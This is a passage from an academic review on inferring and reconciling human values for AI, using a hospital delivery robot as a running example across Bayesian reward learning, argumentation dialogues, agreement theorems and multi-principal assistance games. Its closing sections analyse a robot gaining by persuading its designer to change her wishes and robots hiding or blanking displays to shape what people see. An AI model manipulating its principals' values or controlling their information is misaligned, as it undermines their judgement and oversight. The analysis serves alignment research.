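Another of Rahwan and colleagues' findings counts against the grounded rule. Suppose the designer argues for the ward corridor because the robot is quiet there, and the nurse objects that it was on the ward at two o'clock and woke a patient. A porter says it was in the laundry at two, but according to the lift log it was in the basement. These two replies contradict each other, but if either is right, the nurse is wrong. The grounded rule accepts neither reply, so it doesn't restore the designer's argument. In the experiment, people restored arguments of this form about as much as ordinary ones.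 Their judgements fit Dung's preferred semantics better, which is based on the largest consistent sets of arguments that can defend themselves. Here, both such sets contain the designer's argument.

Acceptability rules can also be poor at predicting what people believe or say. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) argues that such models should include degrees of belief and represent support between arguments as well as attacks. In *Strategic argumentation dialogues for persuasion*, the tuition-fee chatbot's designers cite this work and a 2016 study by Rosenfeld and Kraus to explain why they didn't use Dung's rules to predict its users.

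In the reinstatement experiments, people only had to judge arguments written by someone else. The designer would also have to think of her own arguments under pressure, and give up when she had none left. Many of the tuition-fee chatbot's users moved away from its claim even after it had answered all their objections, although its short lists may partly explain this.

### Reasons behind preferences

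Both lines of research have so far assumed that the designer has wishes to infer or defend. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a model of what people want cannot treat preferences as basic. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason, and that reason determines what the person would want in a new situation.

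One proposal models a decision in three steps. The designer first evaluates each corridor by separate standards, such as speed and disturbance to patients' sleep. She then commensurates these evaluations, deciding how they weigh against each other in this situation. Finally, she chooses a corridor. A reward function contains only the result of the weighing, so one fitted to her choices for laundry deliveries may be wrong for blood samples.

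Sometimes people can't weigh one option against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. Neither option has to be better, and they don't have to be equally good. If the designer were indifferent between the corridors, saving one more second should decide her choice, but it may not if she can't compare speed with sleep. A utility function cannot represent this difference, and in a noisily rational model her hesitation would count as carelessness or indifference.

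Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) take up this critique in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and examine how common the preference-based view is in 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% let preferences stand in for them and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Heavy reliance on preferences was to be expected, because the sample came from papers that cite four influential works, one of which has "human preferences" in its title and three of which train language models or assistants on human feedback. Some of the categories were also hard to apply. The annotators agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as static, so the reported figure of 53% is nearly meaningless. They agreed about 85% of the time on preferences and on utility. The survey is good evidence that this line of research relies on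 preferences, but it doesn't show that relying on them leads to bad results.

One argument for preferences is that an agent has to act in situations nobody has discussed with it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that utility functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a long list of comparisons gives little guidance about a new choice. A list of reasons has a similar problem, since "faster" and "quieter" don't determine a route until somebody has weighed them. A Bayesian agent can use speed and quiet as features and learn their weights, which allows for some of the structure the critics want.

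Preference models have also worked well in practice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, but describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. In another study, economists inferred Danish car buyers' preferences when new-car taxes were very high, then used them to predict the effects of tax rates with little historical data.

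Stated reasons are not necessarily more basic than preferences either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention psychological theories that people's reasons typically justify what they do rather than cause it. The designer could have come up with "because it is faster" only when the robot asked. Her answer would still commit her to a claim the robot could check, but it might not predict her next choice.

A reward function over speed and quiet is probably good enough for a delivery robot choosing between two corridors, as long as the designer can say when the weights change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Their objection is much stronger for an assistant meant to help with everything.

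### Confident mistakes and lost arguments

A wrong model of the human can make the hospital robot very confident of something false. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines agents that are wrong about which options a person had. In the worst case, such an agent takes the person's choice as strong evidence for the opposite of what she wants.

Suppose cleaners close the ward corridor every afternoon, which is when the designer carries parcels herself, and the robot doesn't know this. She has to take the outer corridor, so her route is no evidence about θ, and the probability that sleep matters most to her should stay at 0.40. With β at 0.5, three such trips raise the robot's estimate to 0.997.

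Nothing in the data would alert the robot to its mistake. Its model predicts that a designer who cared most about sleep would take the outer corridor 98% of the time, so three such trips look normal. The robot's confidence also leaves it little reason to check, because a perfectly reliable answer about speed and sleep was worth 2.4 at the start but is now worth only about 0.01. By contrast, the bike recommender declares failure when its user's statements fit none of its models.

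In a persuasion dialogue, the designer could tell the robot that the corridor was closed. But she could also lose an argument in which she was right. Suppose the robot objects to the ward corridor because it has to beep at closed doors. The designer knows that the ward doors stand open at night, but at the end of a long shift she doesn't realize that this answers the objection. She concedes the point about beeping and retracts *ward*, where a more alert colleague with the same knowledge would have won the argument. A robot that acted on her commitment store would then take the slower route every night.

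However, the transcript shows that the argument about beeping decided the dispute, so a night nurse who read the transcript could point out that the doors are open.

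## Disagreement and uncertainty

When the nurse points out that the ward doors are open, she corrects a mistake about a fact. Not every conflict between a person and a robot is of this kind. A robot that receives a surprising order could be in any of four situations:

| Situation | In the hospital | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does not know what the designer wants | She wants quiet, but the robot gives speed a probability of 0.6 | An answer from her |
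| They disagree about a fact | She thinks the ward is empty, but the robot has seen patients there | Evidence |
| They disagree about values | They accept the same facts, but she puts speed first and the robot's rules put sleep first | A decision about whose ranking counts |
| Several people disagree among themselves | The designer wants speed and the night nurse wants quiet | A rule for combining their wishes or choosing between them |

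In its basic form, the Bayesian approach models only uncertainty about what the designer wants. It treats a surprising instruction as evidence about her wishes or as a slip, and cannot represent the possibility that she is misinformed. In a persuasion dialogue, the reasons each side gives can show whether they disagree about a fact or a value.

### An order based on a false belief

Suppose the designer orders the robot to take the ward corridor (F) because she thinks the ward is empty. The robot has just driven past and knows it isn't. She cares most about the patients' sleep but sees no harm in F when nobody is there to wake.

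A robot whose model leaves out false beliefs assumes that the designer knows what it knows. If her orders are reliable, the robot concludes that only a designer who wants speed would send it past sleeping patients, so it becomes certain of θ1. It takes F and expects a value of 10, but the designer gets 0.

A better model treats both her wishes and her belief about the ward, b, as unknown:

P(θ, b | order) ∝ P(θ) · P(b) · P(order | θ, b)

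Let the robot give her a 50% chance of thinking that the ward is empty, whatever she wants, and assume that her orders are otherwise reliable:

| Designer | Probability before the order | Chance that she orders F | Probability after she orders F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants speed | 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wants quiet and knows about the patients | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants quiet and thinks the ward is empty | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 |

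The robot's probability that she wants speed has fallen to 0.75, which is still above the two-thirds threshold, so it takes F, which has an expected value of 7.5, compared with 6.5 for the outer corridor (Q). It would choose Q only if it thought the false belief was more than 75% likely, and it would then be disobeying a direct order because of a guess about her state of mind.

The robot does better if it tells her that the ward is occupied and asks for a new order. With probability 0.75 she repeats F, worth 10, and with probability 0.25 she switches to Q, worth 8. The expected value is 9.5, so telling her is worthwhile if the interruption reduces the value by less than 2. A robot whose model doesn't allow for her having false beliefs would assign no value to telling her, because it is already certain of what she wants.

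In a persuasion dialogue, the robot could ask why she claims *ward*. She would answer "*ward* since *empty*", and the robot would attack the premise with what it has seen. She could then retract *ward* or defend it with another reason, such as *faster*, which would show that she wants speed even with patients there. Neither of them has to estimate how likely she was to be wrong. The Bayesian robot can reach the same result only if its model includes her beliefs, the act of informing her and her likely response. If she would believe the robot only 80% of the time, for example, the value of telling her falls from 9.5 to 9.1.

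Researchers have built models of this kind. Bayesian Theory of Mind, an approach from cognitive science that Rawat and Rust describe, treats people as POMDP planners who may act on false beliefs. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) extends the formula above to a series of actions, each noisily rational given what the person believes the state to be. *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2023) tested such inferences on people. Teams of three searched a Minecraft building for victims and left marker blocks to tell each other which rooms had victims. One player in each team had a different key to the markers, and so could be misled about the rooms. The paper's model identified false beliefs significantly better than chance and about as well as human observers.

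A robot that detects a false belief must also decide whether to mention it. In *MindHelper* (2026), a household robot stays silent unless the belief stops the person from completing a task. When David can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator. This rule avoids needless interruptions, but it would fail in the hospital. The designer's false belief does not stop the parcel from arriving on time, so the robot would say nothing and the patients would wake up. The value-of-information calculation is better because it tests whether the truth could change her order.

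The robot also has to infer what the person believes from what she has seen. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot does this by passively monitoring a person at home, then chooses which objects to notify the person about. The robot's estimate of the person's beliefs was considerably more accurate than the person's beliefs about the world. However, the experiment assumed that the person perceives everything perfectly and recognises objects as the robot does.

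In the original assistance game, both players see the whole state, so the designer cannot be wrong about the ward. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of the state, which makes the best pair of policies NEXP-hard to find in general.

### Agreement by exchanging estimates

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two honest Bayesians with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree. If each knows the other's probability for some event, knows that the other knows this, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal. Neither needs to know what evidence the other has.

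Suppose the designer and the robot both start with a 50% probability that the ward is occupied. Her rota, which is right 80% of the time, shows it as empty, so she estimates 20%. The robot's microphone, which is right 90% of the time, detects patients, so the robot estimates 90%. Each can work out the other's evidence from the other's estimate. If the two sources make independent errors, the combined odds that the ward is occupied are (0.2/0.8) × (0.9/0.1) = 2.25, and both now estimate 69%. In harder cases, they may have to exchange several rounds of estimates.

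Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* mostly rules out the explanation that people go on disagreeing because such a conversation would take absurdly long. Two agents need to exchange on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however much they know. At ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 1,000 messages, leaving out a constant factor, and each message can be as short as two bits. For N agents, the number is on the order of Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps a message needs to get from one agent to another.

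Computation time is a bigger obstacle. Aaronson shows that agents with limited computing power can imitate perfect Bayesians, but they need time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With the same values of ε and δ, the exponent is on the order of a billion, and Aaronson accepts that the procedure is impractical.

The theorem also implies that people should talk to each other very differently from how they do. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050, and Alice says 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob to move to 90% on average, rather than to the 10% or 15% she might expect out of respect for her judgement.

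### Without a common prior

Now suppose the designer starts with a 20% probability that the ward is occupied, because she thinks it usually empties at weekends, while the robot still starts at 50%. They exchange estimates and correctly infer each other's evidence. She ends at 36% and the robot at 69%. Neither has any evidence left to share, so exchanging estimates again will not narrow the gap.

Aaronson argues against accepting such differences as basic. Something must have caused them, such as a career or a kindergarten teacher, and the two people had the same prior before that influence. Tracing the causes back far enough leaves only genes, and it is hard to justify trusting an opinion that different genes would have reversed. This is a reason for the designer to doubt her 20%, but it does not give her a number to replace it. In a dialogue, the robot could ask why she thinks the ward empties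 at weekends, and she might remember that the hospital changed its discharge policy.

Assistance games also usually assume a common prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, for example, let both players know the starting probabilities, so that either can calculate what the robot believes. The hospital robot's designer would have to know that the robot initially gave speed a probability of 0.6.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption and asks how much communication agreement then requires. There are N agents, including people, and M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a number from 0 to 1. For each objective, every two agents must end up within ε of each other's expected value with high probability. Nayebi's lower bound is that in the worst case, any protocol needs at least on the order of

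MN² log(1/ε) bits

even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and that people should settle on a small set of objectives.

The formula alone is weak evidence that the communication required is prohibitive. For 100 objectives, 50 agents and ε = 0.1, it gives about 830,000 bits, or 100 kilobytes, ignoring a constant factor. The amount becomes prohibitive only with vastly more objectives, such as one for every state of the world. The factor N², where N is the number of agents, is also open to doubt. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, derives it by adding up the bits required for each pair of agents. But agents in the model broadcast their messages, so one message might serve many pairs.

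A stronger bound covers a narrower class of protocols, in which the agents first construct a common prior and each bit changes their beliefs only gradually. The number of bits is then at least on the order of

MN² (Dν + log(1/ε))

where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the priors are. A ward with 30 beds, each either occupied or empty, has about a billion states. With two objectives, three agents and ν = 0.1, the bound is about two billion bits. People avoid this cost by discussing a few features of the ward, such as how many beds are occupied, instead of every combination.

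Nayebi also proves that agents without a common prior can always reach agreement after on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. With two objectives (M = 2), three agents (N = 3) and ε = δ = 0.1, the second term alone is about 175 million. The general lower bound for the same case is about 60 bits, so the two results leave open how hard the problem is.

Another way to avoid assuming a common prior is to require a good track record. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) considers a person and a program who make predictions together every day and learn the outcome each evening. Each must be calibrated given the latest two estimates. For example, across all the days when the robot says 70% just after the designer has said 40%, the ward should be occupied on 70% of them. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets this condition, but much simpler programs can too.

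If both sides meet the condition, their predictions come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of days after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, which is again 1,000 at ε = δ = 0.1. Their final predictions are also more accurate than either side's first ones. If they exchange recommended actions instead of numbers, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds. Collina and colleagues show how to convert any prediction program into one that meets the condition. Their method doesn't work on the designer, but one could check her record to see whether she meets the condition.

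### Agreeing too soon

Agreement does not ensure a good decision. Suppose all of tonight's patients are in either the north or the south bay, and the robot's route passes only one of the bays. The designer knows where the patients are, and the robot knows which bay it will pass. Each gives a 50% probability that the robot will pass the patients. They exchange these numbers, agree at once and learn nothing. If the designer had said "they are in the north bay", the robot would have known whether it would pass them. Unlike a protocol that exchanges only estimates, a dialogue protocol that lets each side ask for reasons can bring out this information.

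*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents who agree early can settle on a poor action. It measures the difficulty of a shared decision by k, the smallest number of bits with which a protocol can make the best choice. In some games, the agents immediately agree on an action but get a utility of only 2^(−k/2), on a scale that goes up to 1. For k = 10, this is about 0.03, although ten well-chosen bits would have been enough to make the best choice. Waiting until the agreement is permanent guarantees at least 2^(−k/2), but it can take far more communication than telling each other everything.

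Additional conditions can make agreement more informative. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) proves that agents who meet certain learning conditions also pool what they know. Bedaywi and colleagues instead design a protocol for the particular decision. Their algorithm finds a protocol that comes within ε of any achievable utility, but the number of bits it uses can grow exponentially with the minimum needed for that utility. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for finding a perfect protocol can avoid this growth in general.

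### When nobody is mistaken

All these results concern questions of fact. In Nayebi's model, the agents share each objective and differ only in their beliefs about the state of the world. The method of Collina and colleagues requires an outcome that both sides can observe, and no measurement can show whether speed mattered more than sleep. In their version with recommended actions, both sides calculate with the person's utility function, so it assumes they agree on values from the start.

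Aaronson mentions disputes about beauty and morality, and replies that people with a common prior would also agree on how to interpret ambiguous statements and weigh evidence. But the designer and the nurse disagree about whether they should weigh speed and sleep in the same way.

An assistance game cannot represent a disagreement about values between the designer and her robot, because they share a reward function. If the robot's rules put sleep first and she orders F, the robot can only revise its estimate of θ or treat the order as a mistake. Whether it defers depends on its estimate of her reliability. In value-based argumentation, the designer and the robot are two audiences, and the dialogue can end with their conflict on record. A hospital manager would then know what needs to be decided, but the robot has no route until the manager decides.

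A Bayesian robot always has a route, but the calculation can hide the conflict. Compare one designer who is equally likely to want speed or sleep with a designer who wants speed and a nurse who wants sleep:

| Whom the robot serves | Average value of F | Average value of Q | Average after asking what they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| One designer, with wishes unknown | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| A designer and a nurse, with wishes known | 5 | 7 | 7 |

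The robot chooses Q in both cases. One answer from the single designer is worth 2, because she may want F. Further answers from the designer and the nurse would add nothing, and one of them will be disappointed whatever the robot does. If the robot pooled their orders without recording who gave them, five orders for F and five for Q would look as if they came from one careless person with a very low β.

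### Several people and one robot

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to a robot that serves several people with different reward functions. The robot combines these into a single objective, for example the sum of everyone's rewards or the lowest individual reward. In the hospital example, F gives the designer 10 and the nurse 0, while Q gives them 6 and 8. Q scores higher on both measures, with a sum of 14 against 10 and a minimum of 6 against 0.

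The game is no longer fully cooperative, because the robot maximises the combined reward while each person wants to maximise their own. If the designer convinced the robot that F was worth 20 to her, the combined reward for F would rise to 20 and the robot would choose it. She would gain 4 and the nurse would lose 8. Fickinger and colleagues limit exaggeration in part of their work by making each person's rewards add up to 1. The designer's true values for F and the alternative are then about 0.63 and 0.37, and the nurse's are 0 and 1. F would clearly lose on these values, but the designer can still make the two options tie by pretending that her values are 1 and 0.

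No rule removes the problem of strategic behaviour entirely. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. Suppose people care much more about what the robot will do later than about the demonstrations they give it. A deterministic rule can then give everyone a best strategy that does not depend on what the others do only if it allows just two outcomes or lets one person choose. The hospital could therefore use a majority vote between its two corridors, but the vote would ignore how strongly people feel. If somebody proposes a third route, the hospital must accept some strategic behaviour or put one person in charge.

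Fickinger and colleagues also tested whether a person can mislead a standard learning method. The robot inferred a single reward function from two paths through a grid, one from each of two simulated people. The first person valued two features of the grid and did not care about a third. That person did best with an honest path when the second person valued one of the same features, but did better with a misleading path when the second person cared only about the third feature.

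Demonstrations can discourage lying if they have real consequences. Suppose the designer carries out many deliveries herself before the robot chooses a route, and that her favourite route is worth 0.5 to her and the next best 0.3. She then loses at least 0.2 on every delivery that misrepresents her wishes. If the robot will make only one delivery afterwards, she can gain at most 0.5 from misleading it, so with three or more such deliveries she would lose more than she could gain. Fickinger and colleagues use this reasoning to derive a general limit on misleading demonstrations. With these numbers, a designer who gives more than 25 demonstrations does best to be truthful in at least 90% of them.

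Requiring the robot to act only once is a severe restriction. If it made 1,000 deliveries, the possible gain would be 1,000 times larger and the designer would have to give more than 25,000 demonstrations, which defeats the purpose of having a robot. The benefit is smaller when the two phases are equally long. With three voters, three options and a plurality vote, a voter can manipulate the result by announcing a preference, but not by demonstrating it, in one in nine combinations of preferences.

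Honest demonstrations also have a weakness, because perfectly reliable people show only which option they prefer, not how strongly. Suppose two porters value corridor F at 0.51 and corridor Q at 0.49, while the nurse values them at 0 and 1. The robot sees two people choose F and one choose Q, but the total value is 1.02 for F and 1.98 for Q. If the porters sometimes made mistakes, they would choose each corridor about half the time, which would reveal that their preference is weak.

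Fickinger and colleagues propose a robot that carries out a person's choice only if that person has not made it before. People then have to reveal more than their favourite, and the procedure gives them a reason to rank the options honestly. But a ranking doesn't show how strongly people prefer one option to another, so the best possible total reward can exceed what the robot achieves by a factor on the order of √(m log m) for m options, or about 21 for 100 options, ignoring the constant.

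### Learning the values of a group

A system can represent groups with different priorities separately instead of adding everybody's rewards together. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) use one shared reward function to define what each value means, and a separate set of weights for each group to represent how much each value matters to it. In the hospital, F might score 10 for speed and 0 for sleep, and Q might score 6 and 8. A group that gives speed a weight of 0.8 and sleep 0.2 then values F at 8 and Q at 6.4. A group with the opposite weights values them at 2 and 7.6.

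The program asks members of the society to compare two courses of action, both overall and on each value separately. It assigns each member to the group whose weights best reproduce that member's choices, adjusts the weights and the shared rewards, and repeats. It also favours groups that clearly differ from each other, to avoid creating unnecessary ones.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the program on simulated societies. One had 15 firefighters, who between them had five sets of weights on professional conduct and saving lives whatever the consequences. The program found four groups in eight of ten runs and five in the other two. On new comparisons, the groups' weights reproduced 96.8% of the members' choices, compared with 92.2% for an earlier method. In a driving task with 28 members and 14 sets of weights, the program found four to six groups and reproduced 90.8% of choices, compared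 with 89.0% for the earlier method. These averages do not show whether the errors were spread evenly or fell on a few members with unusual priorities.

The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite medicine as a field where they do. But the designer may count patients as disturbed only if they wake up fully, while the nurse also counts those who stir. The program would have to average the two meanings in the shared reward for sleep. In a dialogue, the designer and nurse could discover that they mean different things by "disturbed".

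Correlated values are also hard to separate. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had this difficulty when inferring individual priorities from simulated route choices on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. If the faster corridor were nearly always also the quieter one, we could learn little from the designer's choices about which quality she valued.

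Learning the groups does not resolve the conflict between them, because the program produces a separate policy for each. That suits a navigation app, which can send two drivers along different roads. But the hospital has one robot and one ward, so somebody still has to choose between the designer's policy and the nurse's.

### Who may change whose mind

When the robot tells the designer that the ward is occupied, it changes her order without changing what she cares about. A persuasive robot might change that too. In an assistance game, θ stays fixed, so the robot has no reason to try. Real wishes can change, and the robot's incentives then depend on which wishes count. Suppose the designer cares most about sleep, and the robot could talk her into caring most about speed:

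| What the robot does | Value by her original wishes | Value by her wishes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her wishes alone and takes Q | 8 | 8 |
| Changes her wishes and takes F | 0 | 10 |

A robot that maximised her later satisfaction would gain 2 by persuading her, and she would then say, if asked, that it had served her well.

A persuasion dialogue aims to change the other side's position, as the chatbot that argued about tuition fees did. But the attempt is at least visible in the transcript. A protocol could let the robot assert facts and attack premises but let only the designer rank values, and the night nurse could check whether the robot had kept to this rule. The rule would not prevent the robot from mentioning only the facts that favoured one corridor. It might also be hard to separate supplying facts from changing preferences. A fact from the robot led the designer to want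 speed only for urgent parcels, and she would probably be glad that it did.

Even a robot that fully shares the designer's goals may have a reason to control what she sees. Emmons and colleagues identify three such reasons, which the hospital can illustrate:

- The robot may need to send a message. If it can report a spill in the ward only by blanking the ward display, the best policy may be to do so, although a blank display also hides other information.
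- It may want to find out what she prefers. If the display shows an empty ward, she will choose F whatever she cares about. If the robot hides the display, she will choose F if she wants speed and Q if she wants quiet.
- It may want to prevent a slip. Suppose F beats Q by 5 on some nights and by 15 on others, equally often, and her β is 0.5. If she knows which kind of night it is, she gains 9.81 on average. If she doesn't, she treats the difference as 10, makes fewer mistakes and gains 9.93.

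The robot does not have to hide the display to learn the human's preferences if she plays optimally or can tell it what she wants. Emmons and colleagues also prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference when one considers the robot's policy as a whole. In their experiments, robots with more private information had a stronger incentive to interfere.

Emmons and colleagues call this behaviour interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the robot's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs. The designer might know that a blank display means a spill, but the night nurse, who has never seen the policy, would probably think the display was broken.
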